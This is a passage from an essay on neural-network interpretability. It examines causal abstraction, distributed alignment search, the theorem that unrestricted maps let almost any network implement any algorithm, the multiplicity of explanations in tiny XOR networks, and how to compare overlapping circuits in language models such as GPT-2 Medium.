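The four states on the left go to four different states on the right, so the recoding loses no information. Geiger, Harding and Icard call a one-to-one recoding like this a translation. In the new variables, *B*₂ is 1 exactly when *A*₃ and *A*₄ are equal, and *C* is 1 exactly when *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal, so the recoded M* is M.

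The recoding makes the interventions more complicated. In M, we can fix *B*₁ at 0 and leave everything else alone. To do the same in M*, we must fix *D*₁ at 0 and also replace the function for *D*₂. *B*₂ must still record whether *A*₃ and *A*₄ are equal, and with *D*₁ at 0 this requires *D*₂ to ignore the first pair and be 1 exactly when *A*₃ and *A*₄ differ. (The article's text fixes *D*₁ at 1 here, but its own map requires 0.) To fix *B*₂ at 1, we must make *D*₂ copy *D*₁, which it had no connection with before.

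The replacement also depends on which function earlier interventions left in place. If we have already fixed *B*₂ at 1 and then fix *B*₁ at 0, *D*₂ has to become a constant 0 rather than a test of the second pair. The theory handles this with a broader kind of intervention, the "interventional", which turns old functions into new ones. A chosen set of interventionals must behave like hard interventions, so that setting one variable doesn't disturb another and a later setting of a variable overrides an earlier one. Every translation supplies a set that meets this requirement.

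A network implements an algorithm if some allowed translation of the network has the algorithm as a constructive abstraction. The article's term for this is "abstraction-under-translation". Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which translations we allow.

Whether a network implements M can depend on which recodings we allow. Suppose *D*₁ and *D*₂ are numbers in a network's hidden layer, and the output is 1 when *D*₂ exceeds some threshold. The network implements M if we allow any one-to-one recoding, but not if we allow only linear recodings, which build each new variable from a weighted sum of the old ones. Under a linear recoding, *B*₁ and *B*₂ would each add a separate amount to *D*₂. For the output to be right, *D*₂ would have to exceed the threshold for "same, same" and "different, different", but not for the two mixed cases. This is impossible because the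 first two values of *D*₂ have the same sum as the last two. If we place no limit on the maps, almost any network implements any algorithm that solves its task, by a theorem discussed in the next part of the argument.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that M* implements M, because for any question such as "what if the first pair had differed?", M* can be altered in a way that gives M's answer. They grant that many people will still feel that M* isn't really doing what M does, and they trace this feeling to what we want from an explanation. Suppose a child who can do the task with shapes and faces now sees a pair of arrows pointing up or down. If she uses M, she only has to apply her check for sameness to the arrows, and the rest works as before. If she uses M*, she has no separate check on the second pair to extend, so we have much less reason to expect that she will handle the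 arrows.

That is a good reason to count them as two for the purpose of predicting new behaviour. But the oddness of the interventions alone doesn't settle the question, because the recoding works in both directions. Someone who started with the variables of M* would find it just as odd to fix *D*₁ in M, because *B*₂ would have to change along with *B*₁ to keep *D*₂ as it was. We need something other than the recoding to decide which variables to start from. In a real network, the neurons and their connections offer a starting point, though not always a helpful one.

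Another approach compares models directly through their common variables. *Equivalent Causal Models* (2020) counts two models as equivalent when they agree on all the "essential" causal information that those variables can express. For M and M*, the result depends on whether *B*₁ and *D*₁ are the same variable, since the same function computes both. If they are the same, the models seem to disagree, because that variable affects the output in M but not in M*. If they are different, the models have only their inputs and output in common, and they agree on how those are related.

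### What follows for sameness

For a fixed algorithm M and a fixed class of allowed maps, such as linear maps, "both implement M" works as a relation of sameness among the networks that implement M. If networks 1 and 2 both implement M, and so do 2 and 3, then 1 and 3 do too. This inference holds only if the class of maps stays the same. If one researcher matches networks 1 and 2 using linear maps, and another matches 2 and 3 using arbitrary maps, we can't conclude that 1 and 3 match under linear maps.

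Abstraction goes in one direction, from detailed to simple, and its steps can be chained. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that one exact transformation followed by another is also an exact transformation. So a network that implements M also implements every abstraction of M. One such abstraction checks only the first pair of inputs, then works out the answer from that check and the remaining two inputs. Because a network can implement more than one algorithm, two researchers who attribute different algorithms to two networks have not yet shown that the networks differ. To show that, they need an algorithm that one network implements and the other doesn't.

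The match and mismatch networks both test whether two bits are equal. If we treat the whole hidden layer of each as one variable, both implement "find out whether the bits are equal, then report it". The match network also implements a finer algorithm, with separate variables for "both are 1" and "both are 0". The mismatch network can't, because its hidden layer is in the same state on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no map from that layer could give "both are 1" different values on those inputs. The two networks therefore run the same computation according to the coarser algorithm, but not the finer one.

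Any two networks with the same behaviour share at least one abstraction. If we ignore everything between the inputs and the output, we are left with a model in which the input determines the output directly, and this model describes both networks perfectly. So if we said that two networks run the same computation whenever they share some abstraction, without choosing a particular algorithm, sameness of mechanism would amount to sameness of behaviour.

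We could instead require the shared abstraction to have at least one intermediate variable that can take different values, but then the relation is no longer transitive. Suppose one circuit, Left, computes *B*₁ and then gets the answer from *B*₁, *A*₃ and *A*₄, and another, Right, computes *B*₂ and then gets the answer from *B*₂, *A*₁ and *A*₂. Left counts as the same as M because they share the algorithm that checks the first pair and then works out the answer. M counts as the same as Right because they share the algorithm that checks the second pair first. But Left does not count as the same as Right. Left's only intermediate variable depends on the first pair and Right's depends on the second, so as long as each input keeps its place, the two circuits share only their behaviour.

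The claim that two networks run the same computation is therefore incomplete until we name the algorithm and the allowed maps. We could compare all the algorithms that each network implements instead of looking for a single shared one, but we would still have to choose which maps to allow.

### Finding the map

N's designers gave it a tidy structure, but training usually spreads a variable across many neurons, each of which also helps represent other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for finding such variables.

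They illustrate the problem with a network that outputs "yes" only when two input bits are both 1. Its two hidden neurons compute

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂,

and it answers "yes" if their sum is more than 1.8. On (1, 1) the sum is 1.88, and on every other input it is 1.28 or less, so the network is always right. The natural algorithm stores the first bit, stores the second, and then checks that both are 1. Suppose we match the first stored bit with *h*₁, take (0, 1) as the base input, and copy from (1, 1). The algorithm now has two 1s and answers "yes". In the network, *h*₁ changes from −0.34 to 0.60 while *h*₂ stays at 0.94, which gives a sum of 1.54, and the network answers "no".

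The failure comes from the coordinates we used. The hidden layer contains the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. If we rotate the hidden state back, the first coordinate is *x*₁ and the second is *x*₂. We can then copy the first coordinate from the source, rotate the result forward, and let the network continue. The neurons now hold 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "yes", as the algorithm predicts.

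We could see the right rotation in the weights in this example, but DAS has to learn it. A researcher picks an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables. The method then draws base and source inputs and computes the algorithm's output after the interchange intervention. It performs the corresponding intervention on the network by rotating the layer's activations, copying the assigned coordinates from the source run into the base run, rotating back, and running the remaining layers. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's. The network and the algorithm stay fixed, so the method searches for a correspondence between them and does not train the network to behave like the algorithm.

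Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output, once translated, equals the algorithm's. If each source input is the same as its base input, the interventions change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. An IIA of 100% means that the algorithm predicts the effect of every intervention tested.

A low score is easy to overrate when there are only two possible outputs. Suppose we test M* for the algorithm M without recoding, and match *B*₁ with the idle variable *D*₁. Copying *D*₁ from the source never changes M*'s output. If we draw the inputs at random, the source and base have the same value of *B*₁ half the time. In those cases M also predicts no change, so M* scores 50%.

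Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on the two-pairs task, using random vectors as the objects, and then applied DAS. The networks solved the task perfectly on vectors that were not in the training data. For the algorithm with both equality checks, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer. A brute-force search that matched variables with blocks of neurons reached only 0.60, and the unrotated alignment closest to the one DAS had learned reached 0.73. So the trained networks implement M if we allow rotations.

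They also tested two other algorithms that solve the task. One computes only the first equality check as an intermediate step and scored up to 0.99. Any network that implements M also implements this algorithm, so its score is not evidence for a rival to M. The other stores the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the final step. Its outputs are always correct, so behaviour alone could not rule it out, but the interventions did, because it never scored above 0.55. The scores for M also fell to between 0.49 and 0.67 in the second and third layers, so the claim that the two checks exist as separate variables holds for only one layer.

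A perfect score can mislead about what a network has computed. The same researchers studied BERT, a language model they had further trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. If someone is in a taxi, for example, they are in a car, but if they are not in a taxi, they may still be in a car. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentence contains a negation, which reverses the answer. DAS found both variables in the ninth layer with an IIA of 1.00. But a second search, within the part of the layer that seemed to hold the relation between the words, found two smaller parts that stored the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The model had apparently stored both words but not yet compared them.

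The definition allows this because the map from a group's values to a variable may itself do some computing. A circuit that stored *A*₃ and *A*₄ in a middle layer and compared them only later would also count as having *B*₂ in that layer, since the map could compare them. In the two-pairs networks, a similar search for the first object's identity inside the first equality variable scored about 0.51, no better than chance. This supports the view that those networks had computed the relation by the first layer. A good test of an algorithm therefore also tests finer algorithms that would explain the same score.

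The researchers also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which could not do the task. IIA did not rise in small networks, but it did in networks whose hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input, because DAS had far more random structure to search. A given IIA score is therefore weaker evidence in a very large layer than in a small one.

### What an approximate match allows us to conclude

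Networks trained on harder tasks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate abstraction by adding three choices to the exact definition: how to measure the difference between two states, how often to test each intervention, and how to combine the results into one number. IIA measures only whether the outputs agree, and averages the results. Researchers must also choose what score counts as a good enough match.

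An IIA of 97% means that the algorithm will predict the network's output for about 97% of interventions drawn in the same way, if the score is the same on new examples. The scores above are probably somewhat too high, because they are the best of three attempts and were measured on the data that DAS used to find the rotation.

The average does not show where the failures are. An example in the longer paper compares the last digit of a sum with the sum of the two numbers' last digits. The two results agree on 55% of pairs and differ by 10 on the rest, where the last digits add up to 10 or more, so the average difference is 4.5. Similarly, the 3% of interventions on which a network departs from an algorithm could all involve one rare kind of input. An earlier definition by Beckers and colleagues uses the largest difference instead of the average, which suits someone worried about rare failures.

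When a network nearly fits an algorithm, we also have to decide which algorithm to attribute to it. Suppose a network fits M except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. We can say that it runs M and makes a mistake on that pair, or that it exactly runs a patched version of M with that exception. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that, strictly, the network implements the patched version. M may still explain more, because it is simpler or because the larger system tends to correct the odd answer. We can describe the network as misrepresenting the pair only if we prefer M. An auditor who wants to predict the network's output on that pair needs the patched version.

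There is some evidence that a good match helps predict behaviour on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate causal variables in language models and found that these variables helped predict how the models would handle variants of a task. In one task, the model had to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variants changed details such as the currency. The prediction depends on whether the new input sets the same internal variables in the same way. A high IIA on the old inputs does not guarantee this, but a researcher can check it.

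When two networks match an algorithm M only approximately, we can be less confident that they respond alike to interventions. If each agrees with M on 90% of the same interventions, they could disagree with each other on as many as 20%, because they may depart from M on different interventions. But if they depart from M on the same interventions and in the same way, they respond identically to every intervention tested, and a version of M modified to match those responses would describe both networks better than M does.

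## Does the causal test pick out one mechanism or many?

If we allow every map between a network and an algorithm, the causal test might accept any algorithm that gives the right outputs. In that case, we could never use it to show that two networks with the same behaviour work differently. Philosophers worried about allowing too many maps long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks, because they wanted to know what makes a physical object a computer.

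### Does a rock run every program?

Geiger, Harding and Icard trace one early answer to Hilary Putnam in the 1960s. On this view, an object runs a program if we can match the object's states with the program's states so that the two change in step. Putnam and John Searle later argued that nearly any object meets this condition for nearly any program.

For example, suppose a program alternates between two states, A, B, A, B, while a rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states. If we match the rock's first and third states with A and its second and fourth with B, the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. But we could also match the same four states with any other sequence of four As and Bs. We chose the map after seeing both sequences, so we learn nothing about the rock from the match.

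David Chalmers replied that an object implements a program only if it has the program's causal structure. He described a program's state as a list of values, like the contents of several memory cells, and required a separate part of the object for each value. The parts must affect one another as the cells do, including in cases that never come up. If changing one cell would change another, changing the first cell's part of the rock must change the second cell's part in the corresponding way. Matching the rock's sequence of states to the program's after the fact doesn't meet this requirement.

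Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's idea more exact by using interventions to test what would happen if a part were different. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that causal abstraction doesn't block the argument about the rock unless we also restrict the maps.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Their theorem concerns an algorithm and a network that do the same task. It allows any one-to-one recoding of the activations in each layer, and it covers interventions that copy values from other runs. Under five assumptions, there is always a recoding that makes the algorithm match the network perfectly:

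- We could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- Different inputs always put a layer in different states, so no layer loses any information about the input.
- For every layer and every possible output, some state of that layer makes the rest of the network give that output without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
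- The network solves the task.

We can illustrate the proof with the algorithm M, which checks whether the bits in each of two pairs are equal and then compares the two results. We number the sixteen inputs from 0 to 15 by reading their four bits as a binary number, so (1, 1, 1, 0) is 14 and (1, 0, 1, 0) is 10. Suppose a network that solves the task has a layer of three neurons, and that each input puts the layer in a different state. We recode the layer so that, on each input, all three coordinates equal that input's number.

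We assign the first coordinate to *B*₁ and the second to *B*₂, and leave the third unused. Each coordinate now identifies the whole input. To read *B*₁, we look up which input the first coordinate identifies and check whether that input's first two bits are equal.

Suppose we now copy *B*₁ from input 10 into the run on input 14. The coordinates become (10, 14, 14). The first pair of input 10 and the second pair of input 14 are both unequal, so M predicts the output "match". No input produces these coordinates, so we are still free to choose which hidden state they stand for. We pick an unused state from which the rest of the network outputs "match". If we do the same for every other mixture of codes, M correctly predicts the result of every intervention.

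We can always find a suitable state because of the third assumption. A small enough change to a hidden state doesn't change the output, so one state that gives the right output has infinitely many neighbours that also give it, which is enough for all the mixtures. The fifth assumption covers unmixed codes such as (14, 14, 14). These must stand for the layer's actual state on input 14, so we can't choose the output, and the network must already give the right answer.

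In this construction, the map runs all of the algorithm except the last step, from hidden state to output. It computes from the mixed codes what the answer should be and puts the network in a state that leads to that answer. The map did a milder version of this with BERT, where it compared two words that the model had stored but not yet compared.

The assumptions are plausible. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with random weights almost certainly meets the second assumption, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. But small networks can fail it. The mismatch network does, because it has the same hidden state on (0, 0) and (1, 1). Some differences between networks therefore remain whichever map we choose, because one network has discarded information that the other still has.

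If two networks solve the same task and meet the assumptions, each implements every algorithm for the task that fits inside it. With unrestricted maps, we could then show that they use different mechanisms only if one is too small for an algorithm that fits in the other. We would also learn little from finding that both implement M, since we could have predicted it from their size and behaviour.

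### What happens when researchers look for the maps

Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn maps from data, because a map can exist without anyone being able to find it. They used the two-pairs task and trained networks with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, much like those in the original experiments with distributed alignment search (DAS). They compared three kinds of map. The simplest matches variables with whole neurons. The linear one rotates or reflects the activations first, as DAS normally does. The non-linear one is a reversible neural network, so we can undo the recoding after an intervention.

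With linear maps, they found the same pattern as the earlier study. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for M, the share of interventions whose result M predicts, was much lower in the third layer than in the first. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The drop with linear maps now seems to reflect the limits of what a rotation can find in the later layers. The earlier results had suggested instead that these networks keep the two equality checks as separate variables only in the early layers.

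They then tried untrained networks. With their most complex map, the best of five attempts reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer of a network with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing. As training went on, simpler maps gradually came to score well too.

The results for language models were more extreme. In the indirect object identification task, a text introduces two people, and then one of them gives or says something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA, where the last letter is the answer. The mango text is ABBA, so the answer is A, Juana. Copying this variable from a text of one type into a text of the other should switch the answer.

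Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The models they used had 31 million to 410 million parameters (weights and biases), and only those with at least 160 million learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, models of every size had near-perfect IIA when their weights were still random.

An algorithm can get a near-perfect IIA score on a random model that can't do the task, because IIA scores the model's output after an intervention, when the map may have already changed the hidden state. The full definition of abstraction also requires the right outputs without an intervention. The random models fail this requirement, so they do not implement the algorithm. Reporting a model's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA, as Sutter and colleagues do, is enough to reveal these cases, but it won't help us compare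 two trained networks that both do the task well.

In the 410-million-parameter model, IIA depended heavily on the map. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but a non-linear map with eight layers gave near-perfect IIA at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. The linear maps' scores roughly followed the model's performance but were sometimes higher, which suggests that even a linear map can partly learn the task.

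### A map that exists but is hard to learn

One result seems to contradict the theorem. The third algorithm for the two-pairs task stores the identity of the first object and does everything else in the final step. Its IIA stayed near 50% for all three kinds of map.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment, because the objects are vectors of real numbers and we can't list all of those. But a computer can represent only finitely many of them, so this probably isn't what went wrong. To look for another reason, Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million random inputs through the network and repeated this with ten random seeds. They never found two inputs with the same hidden state, so the hidden state apparently still contained the information about the first object.

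The non-linear map reached over 99% IIA on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. It could memorise a short list of interventions, but it probably wasn't powerful enough to fit the very complicated function that the proof describes.

The distances between hidden states help to explain this. If two inputs agree on both equality checks, the remaining differences between them don't affect the output, and the network squeezes their hidden states together. In the third layer, the closest two states that agreed on both checks were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest two that disagreed were about 0.015 apart, or roughly 45 times further. Among the inputs, the closest pair that disagreed was only about twice as far apart as the closest pair that agreed. A map that recovers the first object therefore has to magnify differences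 that the network has almost erased.

Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the difficulty of learning a suitable map as a sign that the maps in the theorem are contrived. That is fair for this algorithm, but non-linear maps fitted M easily in the same networks. How easily a map can be learned therefore distinguishes algorithms that the theorem treats alike. This distinction makes sense because the results of the equality checks are easy to read from these networks, while the identity of the first object is hard to read.

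We can therefore compare networks even with non-linear maps. If the same kind of map, trained on the same amount of data, fits an algorithm to one network but not to another, the algorithm's variables are more accessible in the first network. A larger map or more data might remove the difference, so a failed search is evidence only that maps about as powerful as the one we tried don't fit.

### Counting explanations in tiny networks

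Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for a single tiny network without recoding its neurons, which shows that the trouble doesn't come entirely from powerful maps. Their main example is the small network mentioned earlier, which outputs 1 when two bits differ, a function called XOR.

One of their two searches of the network started from circuits. They listed every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and for each part they deleted everything else and checked whether that part still computed XOR. For the circuits that passed, they then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR.

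Even a single neuron can be ambiguous. If *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes *x* + *y* has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on". Later neurons may rule out one reading, but many circuits had several readings that worked for the whole circuit.

The other search started from algorithms. XOR can be built from AND, OR and NOT in 56 ways using at most three levels of gates. For this network, the search covered two of these algorithms, trying every way of matching their steps with groups of neurons and testing each match with interchange interventions.

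| What might not be unique | What they found in the XOR network |
|---|---|
| The circuit that produces the behaviour | 85 circuits without errors |
| The interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| The algorithm that fits the network | Both of the two they tested |
| The place where an algorithm fits | 159 perfect matches for the two algorithms together |

That makes 45,702 explanations, each of which passes the standard test for its type.

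The researchers repeated the searches on many networks trained to compute logic gates, with between two and five neurons in each hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures leave out networks in which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are too low, because they had time to test only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

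Training a network to compute several logic gates at once somewhat reduced the number of explanations. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, the number fell as the number of gates rose to four, but showed no clear decline after that. A network that needs most of its neurons has less room for alternative circuits. Many explanations also remained in a larger network trained on more realistic data, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few small layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

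I̶t̶ would be a mistake to read these numbers as thousands of different mechanisms.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But a network may compute a value in one layer and pass it on to the next, so both explanations can be correct. The circuit test also runs each circuit alone, which shows that the circuit could do the task by itself but not that the whole network relies on it. The finding of two different algorithms is harder to explain away, because they have different intermediate steps and both passed the intervention test.

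Two researchers could therefore study the same network correctly and report different mechanisms. If each had studied a different network, they might have concluded that the networks differ. Before drawing that conclusion, we should check how much the reported mechanism varies across repeated analyses of one network. Agreement is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because two networks that each fit many algorithms are likely to have at least one in common.

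### Simpler maps

The most common way to avoid the theorem is to allow only linear maps. One reason for this restriction is that each neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations before it, so later layers can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. The Pythia results also give linear maps some support, since the scores for linear maps rose as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to favour linear maps for this reason, but that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

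Networks may not always store their variables linearly, however. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks, studied by Csordás and colleagues, that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks represent each symbol by a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the sequence by the vector's length. Another network might store the same sequence with a separate set of directions for each position. Both could repeat the sequence, but a linear map could separate the positions only in the second. If we allow only linear maps, two networks that we classify as different may compute different things, or they may store the same things differently.

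Researchers disagree about how often large language models store variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that they do, including one that found the days of the week arranged in a circle. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a trained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. They describe results like the circle as linear features with more than one dimension. Part of the dispute is about what to call linear, since the circle lies in a flat plane that a rotation can isolate, but no single direction in that plane is enough to determine the day.

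If the maps must be linear, the theorem no longer applies, but many algorithms can still match the same network. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of matches even when they matched variables directly with groups of neurons, without any rotation. So a claim that two networks both implement M under linear maps is informative, but it doesn't imply that M is the only algorithm they share, or that they share all their algorithms.

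We could penalise complex maps instead of banning them. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, the separate classifiers that read information from a network's activations, because a powerful enough probe can learn the answer by itself. Some compared each probe with one trained on a task solvable only by memorising. Others plotted accuracy against complexity, or measured how much information it takes to describe the probe. According to Sutter and colleagues, nobody settled which approach was right.

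In the Pythia experiment, the untrained model needed a map with many layers, while the trained one needed a much simpler one. We could therefore compare two networks by the simplest map that fits an algorithm to each of them. But suppose M scores 99% on one network with a four-layer map and 90% on another with a linear map. The theory doesn't settle which network is closer to running M. Like Doubrovinski's distance between programs, this comparison gives a degree rather than a yes or no, and the result depends on how we measure complexity.

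### New inputs and further training

Geiger, Harding and Icard, by contrast, are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under a very contrived map, because someone who has the map can control the network exactly as the algorithm describes. They suggest reading the theorem's proof as a recipe for that control. But they deny that every implementation gives a good explanation.

I think the recipe offers less than this suggests.

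In the proof, we control the network by choosing a hidden state that leads to the output we want. We could do that to any network without knowing how it normally gets its answers. An auditor usually wants to know what the network does when nobody is intervening on it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard answer the auditor by arguing that we see only a small sample of what a network does and usually want to predict the rest, including how it will behave after more training. A map is therefore useful only if its variables take the right values on inputs we haven't tried. They expect this to work only if the variables are native to the way the network operates.

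A result from Sutter and colleagues supports this approach. They trained a map for the indirect object task on texts with one set of names and tested it on texts with different names. Its IIA was low on the new names, so the map had not found a general variable for the order of the names.

The inputs have to be new in kind, not just unseen, because random models also scored near-perfectly on examples that the map had not seen in training. Someone has to decide which changes should make no difference. For this algorithm, changing the names clearly shouldn't matter, but it is less clear whether the same variable should still work if the text is in another language.

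A low score on new inputs may also occur because the map memorised the old examples or because the network processes the new inputs differently. One way to tell these apart is to test whether a simpler map works on the new inputs. If it does, the complex map caused the low score.

We can compare two networks more strictly by testing whether the same maps still work on new inputs. Suppose both networks implement M on shapes under linear maps. If we then show them arrows, and the same maps keep working in one network but fail in the other, the two share M on shapes but differ on arrows. Whether we call that one mechanism or two depends on which inputs we meant to cover, so we need to specify those inputs in advance.

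Two networks could implement M through equally simple maps today and still change in different ways when we train them on something new. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that predicting these changes requires knowing how a system learns, which a map of its current computation doesn't tell us. An auditor who has compared two networks therefore has to repeat the comparison after an update. Geiger, Harding and Icard also expect the right restrictions on maps to vary between tasks and between kinds of system, and point to work from 2026 on the more complex geometries that models form.

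Some philosophers would restrict the maps differently, by allowing only natural ways of dividing up a system or by requiring an independent account of what its internal states represent. Either restriction might exclude the contrived maps. But as Geiger, Harding and Icard point out, both appeal to something beyond what we can learn from interventions, so their supporters would have to explain how we could recognise a natural division.

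### Accepting several explanations

We could also stop expecting a single answer. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If we want explanations only to predict and control a network, several may serve equally well.

Accepting both explanations works best when they are compatible, like the two true descriptions of the match network. If they imply different results for a test, such as removing a particular neuron, we should run the test rather than accept both.

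In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, choosing the explanation with the fewest parts still left more than one candidate. They also doubt that we should reject an explanation because it uses one more neuron than a completely different one. They suggest asking researchers to show that the parts of the network they leave out make no causal difference. This would exclude circuits that work on their own but play little part in the full network.

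If we accept several explanations of a network, we have to compare networks by all the algorithms that fit them under the same rules. Suppose algorithms P and Q fit one network, and P and R fit another. The networks are then the same with respect to P and different with respect to Q and R. We would call them the same without qualification only if exactly the same algorithms fit both.

Méloux and colleagues could draw up such lists because their networks had a handful of neurons and two input bits. In a language model, researchers can test only the few algorithms they have thought of. Two language models may match on all of those and still differ on one that nobody has tested.

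## Where does one mechanism end when circuits share parts?

Nobody can list every algorithm that fits a language model, so researchers more often compare the circuits behind its behaviours. Circuits in the same network usually share parts, so we have to decide whether two such circuits are two mechanisms or one mechanism that does two things.

### Why circuits overlap

A language model performs many more tasks than it has large components. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, which are the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. Each component adds its output to a running total that every later component can read, so a result computed for one task is available to all the others. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that were in the circuits for all six of their tasks,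 which ranged from addition to school science questions. Fourteen of these were MLP blocks, which probably do general work such as turning words into a form that later layers can use.

Circuits also overlap because networks represent more features than they have neurons, which means each neuron takes part in many features. Two tasks may use the same neurons for unrelated features, so the overlap doesn't show that the tasks share a step.

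Backup components make it harder to say what a circuit contains. When researchers remove an important attention head, other heads sometimes compensate by contributing more, which is known as the Hydra effect. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore miss the main head, because the output barely changes without it. If two paths carry the same information, a search that deletes connections one by one will delete whichever it tests first and then have to keep the other, so two searches of the same network could end up with different paths if they test connections in different orders.

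Whether a backup head belongs to the mechanism depends on what we want to explain. It may play no part in how the intact model gets its answer, but it helps the model get that answer after damage.

### Three ways to compare two circuits

We can compare two circuits by their components, by their connections, or by whether each part does the same job in both. For components or connections, researchers usually divide the number that the circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. This ratio, the Jaccard index, is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common.

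A small example shows how the three can conflict. A network receives two numbers and a cue, "up" or "down". Part A outputs the larger number and part B the smaller. Part C passes on its input unchanged, part D reverses the sign of its input, and the network outputs C plus D. Under "up", C reads A and D reads B. Under "down", C reads B and D reads A.

| Numbers 7 and 4 | A | B | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
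| Cue "up" | 7 | 4 | 7 | −4 | 3 |
| Cue "down" | 7 | 4 | 4 | −7 | −3 |

Both circuits use all four parts, so their component overlap is 1. Each circuit has four connections, not counting those from the input. The circuits have six different connections between them and share only two, the ones from C and D to the output, so their connection overlap is 0.33. If we also left out the output connections, it would be 0.

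It is less clear whether the parts do the same jobs. Suppose we run the network on 7 and 4 under "up", but copy A from a run on 9 and 4 under "down". The output is 9 − 4 = 5, which is right for 9 and 4 under "up", so A's value means the same thing under both cues. If we instead copy D from the "down" run on 7 and 4, the output is 7 − 7 = 0, which is wrong under either cue. D always performs the same operation, but it carries the smaller number under one cue and the larger number under the other. We could say that the network has one procedure, subtraction, and the cue sets the order, or that it has two procedures, one for finding how much larger a number is and one for finding how much smaller.

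Researchers can also test a whole circuit on another circuit's task. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes a version called cross-task faithfulness. The model runs on inputs for task 1, but only the connections in task 2's circuit carry their normal values. The other connections carry values from an altered input, and the score measures how much of the normal behaviour remains. We can run a similar test on the small network by giving it the cue "down", keeping only the "up" connections and setting the others to zero. C and D then receive nothing, and the output is 0. If we instead keep every connection that leaves a component of the "up" circuit, the output is −3, which is correct. The same two circuits therefore fail the test when we choose what to keep by connection, but pass when we choose by component.

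The gap between the two kinds of overlap also appears in real models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies language models that grade text, found much higher component overlap than connection overlap for every pair of tasks. A high cross-task score isn't conclusive either. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes that a circuit may score well on another task partly because it leaves out components that normally work against the right answer.

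### Names and colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did the best-known early study of overlap, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 Medium on two tasks. In the indirect object task, the model has to name the person who receives something. In the coloured objects task, the text might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil.

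They traced each circuit backwards from the output. At each stage they replaced one attention head's output with its output on a slightly different text, and let the change affect only the later parts they were studying. They found three steps in each task:

- In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, which is the name of the giver or the object in the question.
- In the names task, "inhibition" heads then steer later heads away from the repeated name. In the colours task, "content gatherer" heads steer them towards the right object.
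- In both tasks, "mover" heads copy the word they attend to most into the answer.

The two circuits, each made of the most important 2% of heads for its task, had 32 different heads in total and shared 25 of them (78%). The names circuit also had three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which makes the word it attends to less likely. The colours circuit had three content gatherers instead.

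GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, although it always chose one of the three colours in the question. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%.

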